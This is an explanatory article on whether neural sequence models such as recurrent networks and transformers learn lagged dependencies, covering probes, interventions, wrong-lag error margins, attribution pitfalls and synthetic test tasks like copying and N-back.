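# Do neural sequence models learn the lagged dependencies in their training data?

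## What is a lagged dependency, and what counts as having learned one?

A neural sequence model is a network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next reading of a sensor. The last few items are often the best clue, but in some sequences the next value depends on something much further back. When an operator opens a valve at one end of a long pipe, the flow meter at the other end moves only after a delay, so a prediction based only on the meter's latest readings will miss the change.

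In a simple artificial version, the input U is +1 or −1 at random at every step, and the output Y repeats the input 20 steps later, so Y(t) = U(t − 20). For example, the output at step 100 is the input from step 80. The lag, k, is the number of steps between a value to be predicted and the earlier value it depends on, which here is 20. The rule Y(t) = U(t − k) is a lagged dependency. The lagged value is the input from k steps back, here +1 or −1. The lag stays at 20 throughout, while the lagged value can change from step to step.

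Few real dependencies are this clean. Qian and Qian (2026), in *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, study two noisier forms. The first is Y(t) = αU(t − k) + ε(t), where α scales the input and ε is random noise. The second is Y(t) = aY(t − 1) + bU(t − k) + ε(t), where the output also depends on its own previous value, so the lagged input only partly determines it. A sequence can also depend on its own distant past with no separate input. If Y(t) = Y(t − k), for instance, the same k values repeat forever.

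In next-step prediction, the model reads the sequence up to step t − 1 and predicts step t, so it is easy to miscount the lag by one. With k = 20, the lagged value is 20 steps before the value to be predicted but 19 steps before the last item the model has read. Papers also differ in what they count as the lag. *DSSMs* (2026), which proposes a network with an explicit delayed memory, includes a copying task with 32 random symbols, 1,024 zeros of padding, a trigger and then the same 32 symbols again. Its "padding lag" of 1,024 counts only the zeros. The distance from a symbol to its copy is longer because the trigger and other symbols also lie between them.

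The model is given sequences and a loss, which measures how far its guesses fall from the true values. Training adjusts the model's weights step by step to reduce the loss. The model is not given the number 20 or any hint that a delay exists. On the coin-toss sequence, a model that copies the input from 20 steps back has an average squared error of 0. Because the tosses are independent, no other part of the sequence helps, so a model that has not found the lagged value can do no better than guess 0 every time, which gives an error of 1.

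The statement that a model has "learned the lag" covers three claims: the model predicts the signal, its activations (the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output) encode the lagged value or the lag, and its prediction uses what they encode. A low error after training doesn't establish all three. Testing the last two requires looking inside the network, and what one finds there depends on how the network handles the past.

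### Carrying forward and looking back

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores what it retains of the past in a single fixed-size vector, the hidden state. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, write the update as h(t) = g(x(t), h(t − 1)), so the new hidden state is a function of the current item and the old hidden state. The output is a function of the new hidden state alone. This definition covers older designs such as the LSTM as well as recent state-space models. When such a network predicts Y(t) in the coin-toss example, it no longer has access to the input from step t − 20, and whatever remains of that toss has passed through g another 19 times. The network must also keep the later tosses, because each will eventually be the answer, so at any moment it needs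 the last 20 tosses in order.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate vector for every position in the sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the item at that position, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result to it.

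Attention heads move information between positions. A head at position i assigns a weight A(i, j) to each position j ≤ i, and these weights sum to one. It then adds the vector W_O Σ A(i, j) W_V x(j) to the residual stream at i, where x(j) is the residual stream at position j and W_V and W_O are learned matrices that select what to copy and how to write it. For the coin-toss sequence, a head at position t − 1 could put nearly all its weight on position t − 20 and copy the toss there. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. In a lag rule, the lag determines where the head reads, and the head copies the lagged value.

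An attention head that compared only the content of the items could not find the one at the right lag, because a +1 from 20 steps ago looks the same as a +1 from 19 steps ago. A transformer therefore needs a positional encoding, a signal that marks each item's position in the sequence. Some transformers add a position code to each item at the input, and others include the distance between two items in the comparison that every attention layer makes.

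A recurrent network must store what it has read in its hidden state, while a transformer can look back at earlier inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that this difference can matter greatly on a lookup task, in which the model reads N symbols and then a number, and must output the symbol at that position. A one-layer transformer can do this with vectors whose width grows only with the logarithm of N, but a recurrent network needs a hidden state of at least N bits. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) similarly prove in *Repeat After Me* that a network with a fixed-size state cannot reliably copy a random string that holds more bits than the state does. When they trained models to copy strings of up to 300 symbols, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state network.

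A fixed lag is an easier test than either task. In the lookup task the position arrives last, so the network has to keep everything, whereas with a fixed lag it can drop each value after using it. Storing twenty coin tosses takes 20 bits, and Jelassi and colleagues estimate that a state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They add that a network with enough room may still fail to learn to use it. So for short lags, training is more of a difficulty for a recurrent network than storage. A transformer's advantage requires more memory, since it has to keep vectors for all the positions it may need to use.

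### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a model's activations. They freeze the model, run it on many sequences and record, for example, the hidden state just before each prediction. Then they fit a simple function, usually a linear one of the form Wh + b, that takes the recorded vector h and estimates the toss 20 steps before the predicted value. If the estimates remain accurate on new sequences, the lagged value is decodable. The result always depends on both the activations and the kind of probe. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe may recover what a linear one cannot. A flexible probe can also succeed by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, so careful studies add controls. Even a well-controlled probe measures only what is available in the activations, as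 *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it, not what the model does with it.

An intervention edits the input or the activations to test whether the prediction depends on what was edited. The simplest intervention here is to flip the toss at step t − 20 and run the model again. If the model follows the lag rule, its prediction for step t flips and its predictions for the neighbouring steps do not change. A model makes functional use of a piece of information when changing that information alters the prediction as the rule requires.

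Editing the input shows that the prediction depends on the toss, but not which activations carry that information. To find them, researchers edit the activations themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes two common methods. Activation patching runs the model on one sequence and replaces some of its activations with those from a second sequence. If the sequences differ only in the toss at t − 20, and the patch changes the prediction to the one the model makes for the second sequence, the patched activations carry information about the toss that the model uses. Amnesic probing takes the direction w that a linear probe found and removes it from the activation vector h, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. If the prediction then gets worse, the model was probably using that information, though the removal may also have damaged something else. If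 the prediction doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have a second copy of the information or compute the same prediction another way.

### How the three claims come apart

A model can use the lagged value perfectly and still predict badly. Suppose Y(t) = 0.3U(t − 20) + ε(t), where U and the noise ε each have variance 1. Even the best possible predictor accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in Y, because the rest is noise. Someone who looked only at the error might conclude that the model had learned nothing.

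A model can also predict well without encoding the lagged value. Suppose the output depends mostly on its own previous value, Y(t) = 0.95Y(t − 1) + 0.1U(t − 20) + ε(t), where the noise ε(t) has a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that ignores the input and multiplies the previous output by 0.95 accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation, while the best possible predictor accounts for about 95 per cent.

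If the input to the exact 20-step copy repeats every seven steps, the toss from 20 steps back always equals the toss from 6 steps back, so a model that reads 6 steps back predicts without error. A probe for the lagged value also succeeds, because the two values never differ in these data. Only an intervention reveals that the model uses the wrong lag. Flipping just the toss at step 80 changes the true output at step 100, but it changes this model's prediction at step 86.

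It makes sense to look for the lag k in a model's activations only when k differs between sequences. If every training sequence has a lag of 20, a probe would only have to predict a constant, so it has nothing to learn. The lag may then be encoded in the weights, for example in those that make a head attend 19 positions back, while no activation varies with it. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) used sequences that follow the same transition probabilities at different lags, so a transformer has to work out from the context which lag applies.

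Encoding without use is the case that most often misleads, and it can arise in a recurrent network before any training. *Memory and Information Processing in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) notes that any randomly connected network with stable dynamics keeps a short-term memory of its input. The standard measure of this memory is how much of a past input's variance a linear readout can reconstruct from the current state. *Memory of recurrent networks* (2023) traces this measure to Herbert Jaeger's 2002 work. In the coin-toss example, the past input is 19 steps back. If a random network's size and dynamics let it retain an input that long, a probe will find the lagged value even though the network has never seen the output sequence and cannot predict it. Probing a trained recurrent network therefore gives little evidence about learning without an untrained network for comparison.

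Training does not reliably remove information that a model has no use for. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered linguistic properties from language models even when the models could not use those properties for their task. A forum post, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, offers a closer parallel to the coin tosses. It describes a small transformer trained on sequences in which a random "coin" mattered for a while and then stopped mattering. Information about the coin stayed in the residual stream long afterwards. A model cannot, however, use a value that its activations do not contain, so *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats extractability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for use.

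A model may even hold the right value and give the wrong answer. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) describe a test in which a language model reads a list that pairs entities with tasks, then some filler, then a question about one entity. On the trials where the open model gpt-oss-20B named the wrong task, a probe picked out the right one 73 per cent of the time. This does not establish that the model loses the information between its activations and its output, as Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a counterexample that also applies to the coin tosses. Suppose a model scores both possible answers and outputs the one with the higher score. Its score for −1 is always 0. Its score for +1 is −1 when the lagged value is +1, and −2 when it is −1. The model answers −1 every time and is wrong half the time, yet the lagged value can be read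 exactly from its scores. Whether the model "uses" that value depends on which output one measures, because flipping the lagged toss changes the score for +1 but not the answer.

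## Why does good prediction not show that a model found the right lag?

A wrong lag is useless for predicting the coin-toss sequence, but most real inputs change more slowly. The temperature of a tank at noon is close to its temperature a minute earlier, so a model that uses the temperature from the wrong minute still predicts nearly the right value. Qian and Qian calculate how much using the wrong lag adds to the prediction error, and how much data it takes to detect the mistake. A sequence can contain overwhelming evidence for one lag even though a neighbouring lag predicts almost as well.

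### The cost of a wrong lag

In the rule Y(t) = αU(t − k) + ε(t), the input U has mean zero and variance σ_U², and the noise ε is Gaussian with variance σ² and independent of the input. The input's autocorrelation, ρ(m), is the correlation between two inputs m steps apart. For coin tosses, ρ(m) is 0 for every m ≥ 1, while an input with ρ(1) = 0.95 changes little from one step to the next.

A predictor with the right lag outputs αU(t − k). Its error is just the noise, so its mean squared error is σ², and no predictor can do better. A predictor that uses the wrong lag k′ with the same gain α outputs αU(t − k′), and its error is

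α[U(t − k) − U(t − k′)] + ε(t).

Because the noise is independent of the input, the mean squared error is σ² plus α² times the average squared difference between the two inputs. This extra error is the forecast margin, Δ. Both inputs have variance σ_U² and their covariance is σ_U²ρ(|k − k′|), so on average

Δ = 2α²σ_U²[1 − ρ(|k − k′|)].

Suppose that α, σ_U and σ are all 1, that ρ(1) = 0.95, and that the wrong lag is off by one. Then Δ = 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The right lag gives a squared error of 1, the wrong lag gives 1.1, and always predicting zero gives 2. The wrong lag therefore achieves 90% of the possible improvement over predicting zero. Someone who saw an error of 1.1 and didn't know that noise accounts for 1 of it would have no reason to suspect that the model had the wrong lag.

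### The evidence in a whole sequence

Now suppose someone knows everything about the rule except the lag, and wants to decide between k and k′. They can compare how probable the observed outputs are under each lag. With Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities changes at each step by

[(Y(t) − αU(t − k′))² − (Y(t) − αU(t − k))²] / (2σ²).

If k is the true lag, each step adds Δ/(2σ²) on average to the evidence against the wrong lag, so n steps add D = nΔ/(2σ²). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how well data from one distribution can rule out another. It grows with every step, but the wrong lag's average squared error stays near 1.1 however long the sequence is.

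If both lags were equally likely at the start, the best detector chooses k when the total log ratio is positive and k′ when it is negative. Because of the noise, the total varies around D with a variance of 2D. The detector makes a mistake when this Gaussian quantity falls on the wrong side of zero, which happens with probability

Φ(−√(D/2)) = Φ(−√(nΔ)/(2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

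With Δ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, D is 50 and the probability of a mistake is Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. With 100 steps the best detector is wrong about 6 per cent of the time, and with 10 steps about 31 per cent. The wrong lag adds 0.1 to the squared error in each case. Qian and Qian use the same formulas to find the range of margins in which the right lag is easy to detect but a wrong one adds little error. For 1,000 steps and unit noise, the best detector is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time once the margin exceeds about 0.011. Anyone who treats an extra error of 0.1 as negligible would therefore accept many wrong lags that the data clearly rule out.

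The detector adds up squared prediction errors, which training also tries to reduce. The forecasting loss therefore contains evidence about the lag, but only as a difference between two predictors on the same data. An error of 1.1 is little evidence by itself, but if another predictor's error is 1.0 over the same 1,000 steps, the comparison shows which one uses the right lag. For a fixed process, this gap doesn't shrink as the data grow, so a sufficiently flexible model trained to the lowest possible error on unlimited data would have to use the right lag, but real training stops short of that.

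A small margin also weakens the training signal. Qian and Qian trained a small gate to choose between candidate lags by forecast error alone, and reduced the margin per step while keeping the total evidence nearly constant. The initial gradient, which determines how training first adjusts the weights, shrank in proportion to the margin. But the gate's accuracy didn't fall steadily as the margin shrank, so a small margin alone doesn't predict that a model will get the lag wrong.

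### Re-fitted coefficients, neighbouring lags and past outputs

In the calculation so far, the wrong-lag predictor has the true gain α, but a trained model would adjust its coefficients to the lag it uses. The best coefficient for U(t − k′) is αρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two inputs. Using it lowers the margin to α²σ_U²(1 − ρ²). The margin falls from 0.1 to 0.0975 when ρ = 0.95, and from 1 to 0.75 when ρ = 0.5.

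A network can also combine inputs from several wrong lags. Suppose that each input equals ρ = 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise, and that a model reads the inputs at lags k − 1 and k + 1 but not at the right lag, k. With the best weights, its extra error is (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²), or about 0.051, roughly half what it would be if the model read only one of those inputs.

Past outputs provide another substitute. In the rule with output memory, Y(t) = aY(t − 1) + bU(t − k) + ε(t), the previous output already contains bU(t − k − 1), and that input resembles the lagged value. Qian and Qian show that after a predictor with lag k′ re-fits all its coefficients, the margin is

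Δ = b² Var[U(t − k) | Y(t − 1)] (1 − r²).

The variance term is the part of the lagged input's variation that the previous output cannot predict. r is the correlation between U(t − k) and U(t − k′) after subtracting from each the part that Y(t − 1) predicts. The margin is small if the previous output nearly determines the lagged input, or if the input at the wrong lag predicts most of what remains.

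In one of their examples, the coefficient on the previous output is a = 0.3, the gain on the input is b = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.85. The true lag is 2 and the wrong lag is 1. With all coefficients fixed, the wrong lag adds 0.075 to the mean squared error. Re-fitting the gain lowers this to 0.069, and re-fitting the coefficient on the previous output as well lowers it to 0.046. The second re-fit helps because the previous output contains a noisy copy of U(t − 3), so the model has information from both sides of the missing input, U(t − 2). The noise variance is only 0.04, so the wrong lag still more than doubles the squared error, even with these substitutes for the missing input.

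### Periodic inputs

If the input repeats exactly every P steps, then ρ(P) = 1, and the margin between two lags one period apart is zero. The evidence D is also zero, however long the sequence, so the best detector can only guess between them. For the seven-step input described earlier, a lag of 20 cannot be distinguished from 6 or 13. A sequence that repeats itself has the same problem, because any sequence with Y(t) = Y(t − k) also satisfies Y(t) = Y(t − 2k).

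Real signals rarely repeat exactly, so small irregularities can reveal the right lag given enough data. If inputs one period apart have a correlation of 0.999, and the gain and variances are all 1, using the wrong lag adds 0.002 to the mean squared error. The best detector then needs about 5,400 steps to choose the wrong lag less than 5 per cent of the time. Synthetic tests can avoid this problem by using independent random inputs.

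### Choosing a lag by its forecast error

One way to estimate an unknown lag is to train a separate predictor for each candidate and keep the lag whose predictor has the lowest squared error on held-out data. Because training is imperfect and the held-out set is finite, each measured error differs from the error that the best predictor using that lag would have on unlimited data. Qian and Qian call the largest such difference across the candidates the total objective distortion, τ. They prove that this method always chooses the right lag if Δ > 2τ, where Δ is now the re-fitted margin of the closest wrong lag.

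The measured error of the right lag k is at most r(k) + τ. The measured error of any wrong lag k′ is at least r(k′) − τ, which is at least r(k) + Δ − τ. The wrong lag's measured error is therefore higher by at least Δ − 2τ, which is positive when Δ > 2τ. If Δ = 2τ, a tie is possible.

The condition is a very cautious guarantee, because the method can still succeed when the condition fails. This can happen when the distortion affects all the candidates in the same way. In the example with a margin of 0.1, chance variation in the noise gives the average squared error over 1,000 steps a standard deviation of about 0.045, so 2τ is about as large as the margin. But the same noise enters both candidates' scores and largely cancels in the comparison, and the best detector almost never makes a mistake on 1,000 steps.

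Qian and Qian tested the method from end to end on the rule with output memory, using 72 combinations of memory, input autocorrelation, noise and gain. They trained 3,456 neural predictors, each for one candidate lag, and made 5,184 selections with held-out sets of three sizes. These counts imply two candidates per selection, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. The selections were wrong in 38.46 per cent of cases. Ordinary linear regression was wrong in 37.50 per cent, so the neural networks weren't the main cause of the errors.

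The data sets were small, with 16 to 256 training examples and 8 to 128 held-out examples. The median distortion was 0.81, while the largest margin in the experiment was 0.25, so very few selections could meet the condition. Only 84 of the 5,184 neural selections did, and none of these was wrong. The theorem makes a wrong choice impossible once the condition holds, so this result checks the calculations but adds no independent support for the theorem.

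The other selections are more informative. Qian and Qian define a stability ratio, corresponding to Δ/(2τ), that exceeds 1 when the condition holds. The share of wrong selections fell as this ratio rose, with a rank correlation of −0.905. The link was much weaker for individual selections. A wrong choice had a correlation of −0.20 with the logarithm of the ratio and −0.08 with the logarithm of the margin alone. The ratio is also hard to use in practice because calculating τ requires the ideal errors r(k), which in these experiments came from the known rule.

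Larger data sets largely solve the problem. In a milder version of the test, with more training and held-out data, 99.74 per cent of selections were correct. In a separate study of the rule without output memory, about 10 per cent of selections failed because a finite held-out set reversed a correct ranking, and about 3 per cent failed because the trained predictors themselves ranked the wrong lag first. Qian and Qian also inserted known delays into data from a chemical plant simulator and compared 21 candidate lags. Errors again became more common when limited data made the candidates hard to separate.

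All of these are small predictors that receive a list of candidate lags in advance. A large recurrent network or transformer has no such list and can blend many inputs, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often it would find the right lag. But because it can blend inputs, it has more substitutes for the right lag than a predictor that must use a single lag.

### Correct reports of the lag

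A model can even identify the right lag but base its forecast on something else. In the abstract of their paper's first version, Qian and Qian reported a masking test on forecasters that had identified the correct lag. The forecast did not use the history at that lag in 55.4 per cent of cases for N-HiTS, a network that combines forecasts made at several time scales, and in 92.7 per cent for a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the sequence. The revised version, which contains the stability theorem, omits this test, so the test's figures deserve less weight than the results above.

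*From Recoverability to Functional Use* tests networks trained to produce a forecast and a separate report of the lag, with the true lag as the label for the report. The researchers zeroed the input at the reported lag and its immediate neighbours, then compared the effect on the forecast with that of zeroing 20 other stretches of equal width and similar energy. They also looked at cases in which the data clearly identified the lag, the report was correct and the forecast was close to the best possible. In these cases, they slightly changed one input at a time, and the input with the strongest effect on the forecast lay on average about 9 steps from the reported lag for N-HiTS and 13 for the TCN.

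This mismatch is less surprising because the forecast did not depend on the report, and the forecast error counted only a tenth as much as the report error in training. On the full test set for the rule without output memory, the TCN had a mean squared error of 1.673, barely better than the 1.695 from always guessing the mean. A classical method that first picked the most likely lag reached 1.189. The TCN had therefore learned to report the lag much better than to forecast. Some of its near-optimal forecasts may come from very noisy sequences, where guessing the mean is almost as good as using the right lag.

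The low weight on forecasting doesn't fully explain the mismatch, which persisted when Qian and Qian raised that weight to 1 and then to 10. Penalizing disagreement between the reported lag and the forecast didn't reliably reduce the mismatch either. The two agreed better in networks whose forecast could use past inputs only through the reported lag.

### Attribution in autocorrelated series

Researchers often use attribution methods to find which lag a trained model uses. These methods score each input by its influence on the prediction, but similarity between nearby inputs can distort the scores too. Tunyi (2026) gives a two-step example in *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*. The series follows X(2) = δX(1) + ε, and a model predicts X(3) as βX(2), so it uses only the value at lag 1.

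A score could measure how the expected prediction changes when only X(1) is known. For the model βX(2), which does not use lag 2, this score is |βδ| times the average absolute deviation of X(1). It is not zero, because X(1) gives information about X(2). The score is exactly the same for the model βX(2) + γX(1), which does use lag 2, if γ = −2βδ.

Not all the methods Tunyi tested made this mistake. ShapTime gave lag 2 a score of 1.27 in the model that does not use it, but KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP correctly gave it zero. FIT and WinIT made the opposite mistake, giving lag 2 a score of zero in the model that uses it. Both methods replace an input with a plausible value based on the other inputs. This replacement is least sensitive when the neighbouring inputs nearly determine an input, because the new value is then close to the old one and the prediction hardly changes.

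Whether a model uses an input can depend on how use is defined. Suppose X(2) is exactly δX(1), with no noise, and a model predicts βX(2) + γ[X(2) − δX(1)]. The term in brackets is always zero on real data, so the predictions are identical to those of βX(2). Gradient methods, which measure how the prediction would change if a single input were nudged, still give X(1) a nonzero score. Tunyi counts this as an error because the nudged input could never occur in the data, a standard based on the model's behaviour on the data it will meet. But if functional use means that changing the input changes the prediction, the gradient is right, because X(1) is part of the model's computation.

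The choice also affects how researchers compare attribution methods. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) evaluates explanations of recurrent and convolutional forecasters by replacing the quarter of time steps that a method ranks highest with values predicted by a linear model of the series. The more the forecast changes, the better the explanation scores. This keeps the inputs realistic, but a method's score rises little for finding a step that the forecaster uses if other steps predict that step's value well.

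*Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It measures the relevance of each lag in classical seasonal models and recurrent networks, and one of its methods fills in a missing input with the model's own one-step forecast. The measures showed the expected lags in almost all cases, which is good evidence that they work when a model has learned those lags. A harder test would use models known to rely on a substitute for the expected lag, where a measure that returned the expected lag would be wrong.

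Researchers can also check the data before fitting a model. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) covers networks in which one lagged variable changes the effect of another. Kuskova and her coauthors prove that if the inputs depend on each other, different accounts of these effects can fit the observed data equally well. They recommend calculating the effective rank of the covariance matrix of the lagged inputs, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which those inputs vary. For example, 20 consecutive values of an input that repeats every seven steps can vary in at most seven independent directions, so the data cannot separate all 20 lags.

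Kuskova and colleagues also suggest training the model twice from different random starting points and comparing the structures it learns. The two runs agreed for air-quality data from Beijing but disagreed for a set of development indicators, even though the effective rank there was high enough for recovery to be possible. Disagreement is a clear warning that a learned structure may be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right, because both runs may have learned the same wrong structure.

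## How are synthetic sequences built to test for a known lag?

Researchers choose the lag and write the rule for a synthetic sequence, so they know which earlier value sets the current one. They can also calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, which is rarely possible with real data. For example, they can calculate it for a slightly noisy version of the coin-toss copy.

### A binary copy with random flips

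A simple example is a single stream of 128 binary symbols with a lag of k = 20. The first 20 symbols are random. After that, each symbol repeats the one 20 steps earlier with probability 0.9 and is its opposite with probability 0.1. Without these random flips, the stream would repeat exactly every 20 symbols, making lags of 20 and 40 indistinguishable.

Researchers usually score such predictions by cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. The best possible prediction gives probability 0.9 to the symbol from 20 steps back. Its loss per step is

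−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits.

A model with no information about the lag can only give each symbol a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit.

The first 20 symbols are unpredictable, so even a perfect model has a loss of 1 bit on each of them. The lowest possible average loss over the whole sequence is therefore (20 × 1 + 108 × 0.469)/128, or about 0.55 bits. Someone who expected 0.469 might keep training a perfect model in the hope of improving it. Reporting the loss only from step 21 onwards avoids this confusion. Many programs use natural logarithms, which give 0.325 instead of 0.469 and 0.693 instead of 1.

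Losses between 0.469 and 1 bit are harder to interpret, because models that use different symbols can have the same loss. The symbol from 40 steps back matches the current one with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so a model that uses it can reach a loss of 0.68 bits. A model that uses the symbol from 20 steps back but overconfidently gives it a probability of 0.99 also has a loss of about 0.68 bits. Accuracy distinguishes the two models, since the first is right 82 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. No combination of earlier symbols that excludes the one 20 steps back gives a loss below 0.68 bits, so a loss clearly below that shows that the model has information from exactly 20 steps back.

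This stream is a simple case of the sequences that D'Angelo and colleagues used. Theirs use a larger alphabet, and a table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each symbol given the one k steps back. This is equivalent to interleaving k separate Markov chains, one symbol at a time. The design requires the model to find the lagged value, which is all a copying task tests, and also to learn which symbols tend to appear k steps after each symbol.

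### The copying and adding problems

In a continuous delayed copy, a longer lag also gives a recurrent network more to store. The copying problem, a standard test for recurrent networks, can lengthen the lag without adding symbols to store. *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* (Henaff, Szlam and LeCun, 2016) describes an input of S random symbols, then T − 1 blanks, a signal to begin recall and S more blanks. The network must output blanks until the signal has passed and then reproduce the S symbols in order. Papers usually quote T, but each symbol returns T + S steps after it appeared, so k = T + S.

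In the usual version of the copying task, the network must remember ten symbols from an alphabet of eight, which is 30 bits whatever the delay. *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) makes the general point that the amount a network must store depends on the number and variety of symbols, while the delay only affects how long it must store them.

A network with no memory can output blanks at the right times and guess the last ten symbols. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) gives the average loss of this strategy as 10 log(8)/(T + 20), using the natural log. The loss is 0.020 for T = 1,000 and 0.010 for T = 2,000, which looks nearly perfect even though the network has recalled nothing. Averaged over only the ten recall steps, the loss is log 8, or 2.08.

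A network can also stay at this baseline for a long time before it learns. *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes a network whose loss stayed near 0.010 for about 5,000 training iterations and then dropped to zero, so anyone who stopped the run after 4,000 iterations would have recorded a failure.

In the adding problem, the network reads a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, two of which are marked, and must output the sum of those two at the end. Always answering 1 gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the sum, which is exactly 1/6, or about 0.167. (*State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), a survey, incorrectly gives 0.1767.) A network that retains only one of the two numbers can halve this error.

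The adding problem tests whether a network can retain information over many steps, but it is a poor test of a known lag. Henaff and his coauthors solve it by hand with a hidden state of a single number. At each step, the network adds max(0, x + m − 1) to a running total, where x is the current number and m is 1 if that number is marked and 0 if not, so unmarked numbers add nothing. The network gets the right answer even though the total contains no information about when the marked numbers arrived.

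The filler between a value and its recall also affects whether a network learns the task. In one task from Hochreiter (1997), the LSTM paper, a sequence begins with x or y, continues for 99 steps and ends with the same symbol it began with. When the filler was always the same, a rival network that compresses predictable stretches learned the task in a third of its trials. It failed when the filler was random, whereas the LSTM succeeded with both kinds. In a harder version, the filler had a random length and a trigger symbol marked the end, so the network couldn't rely on counting a fixed number of steps.

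### Square waves, N-back sequences and delay equations

A delayed square wave tests whether a network can track how long ago an input occurred, without requiring it to keep symbols in order. Kent and Murray (2024), in *A Technical Note on the Architectural Effects on Maximum Dependency Lengths*, give a network an input of zeros with one run of five ones, and the correct output is the same run some steps later. They define the lag l as the gap between the end of the first run and the start of the second, so k = l + 5.

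A network that always outputs zero is right at 95 of the 100 steps, so Kent and Murray weight the loss to give the ones and the zeros equal influence. They count a sequence as a success if the output matches 90 per cent of the ones and more than 95 per cent of the zeros. With five ones and 95 zeros, the network must get all five ones right but can get four zeros wrong, so it could output nine ones in a row and still pass, as long as the correct five were among them. The longest gap any of their networks learned by this criterion, 50 steps, is therefore exact only to within a few steps.

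*Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (Gong and Zhang, 2024) uses the N-back task from psychology. Each sequence has 24 letters, and the model must classify each letter by whether it matches the one N places earlier. The model gives its answer at the same step as the current letter, so k = N. Eight of the letters match and 16 do not, so a model can score 67 per cent by always answering "non-match".

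Unlike copying, the task requires a comparison and never requires the model to output the earlier letter, so a shortcut is possible. With N = 3, a model could answer "match" whenever the current letter appeared anywhere in the last three places. If the non-matching letters are chosen at random from the 20 consonants in use, only about a tenth of them will match a letter one or two places back. The shortcut then scores about 93 per cent without using the exact lag.

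Delay equations are closer to physical systems. The best known is the Mackey–Glass equation, which Michael Mackey and Leon Glass proposed in 1977 as a model of blood-cell production:

dx/dt = 0.2x(t − τ)/(1 + x(t − τ)¹⁰) − 0.1x(t).

With the common choice τ = 17, x varies irregularly even though the equation contains no randomness. If a researcher records x once per time unit, x(t) depends on x(t − 1) and on the curve between t − 18 and t − 17, so even here k is not a single whole number.

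A Mackey–Glass series is a better test of forecasting than of whether a model has found a lag. The delay is known, but the curve is smooth and a handful of other past values can stand in for the delayed one, so a good forecast is weak evidence that the model uses the delay. Methods that look for the delay in the data can go wrong for similar reasons. *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems* (2026) scanned a range of lags to find where one series best reconstructed another. In one example, the score peaked at about five steps although the system contained only a one-step coupling. The peak can also move with the number of past values used in the reconstruction.

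### Blocking the shortcuts

When inputs are independent, a model cannot substitute a neighbouring value for the lagged one. By Qian and Qian's formula, getting the lag wrong by one step adds 20 times as much prediction error with independent inputs as with an autocorrelation of 0.95, if the predictor keeps the true gain.

Starting the pattern at a random step blocks a different shortcut, which is to rely on absolute position. If the square wave always began at step 10, a network could output ones at a fixed step without using its input. A transformer that encodes absolute positions could similarly learn separate rules such as "at position 57, copy position 37" without learning the general rule of copying from 20 steps back. Researchers can also guard against this shortcut by testing the model at positions it was not trained on.

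Lures help distinguish a model that reads the exact lag from one that reads a nearby position. In an N-back sequence, a lure is a letter that matches the one N − 1 or N + 1 places back but not the one N places back. The binary stream already contains lures, because at about a quarter of the predictable steps the symbols 19 and 21 steps back both differ from the one 20 steps back. A model that uses the exact lag is right at 90 per cent of these steps, while one that reads either neighbour is right at 10 per cent. A model that takes a majority vote of all three symbols is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but 10 per cent of the time on the lures.

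Another control limits how much of the sequence the model can see. With a context window of 19 symbols, the binary stream is unpredictable, so the best possible loss is 1 bit. With 20 symbols, it falls to 0.469 bits. The researcher has to shorten the input itself, because limiting the range of each attention head still lets information reach the last position through intermediate positions in a transformer with several layers. In a recurrent network, the hidden state must also be reset at the start of the window. Very short inputs can worsen the predictions of a model trained on long ones, so the fairest comparison is between windows of 19 and 20 symbols.

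Research on causal discovery, which tries to recover which variables influence which, uses the same idea. *Learning Temporal Causal Structure via Smooth Differentiable Optimization* (2026) varied the longest lag that a model could represent. Performance dropped sharply when the true lag was 5 or 10 and the limit was 3, while a limit above the true lag did little harm. However, raising the limit from 3 to 5 for a true lag of 5 brought only modest gains, so a high enough limit does not ensure that the model finds the dependency.

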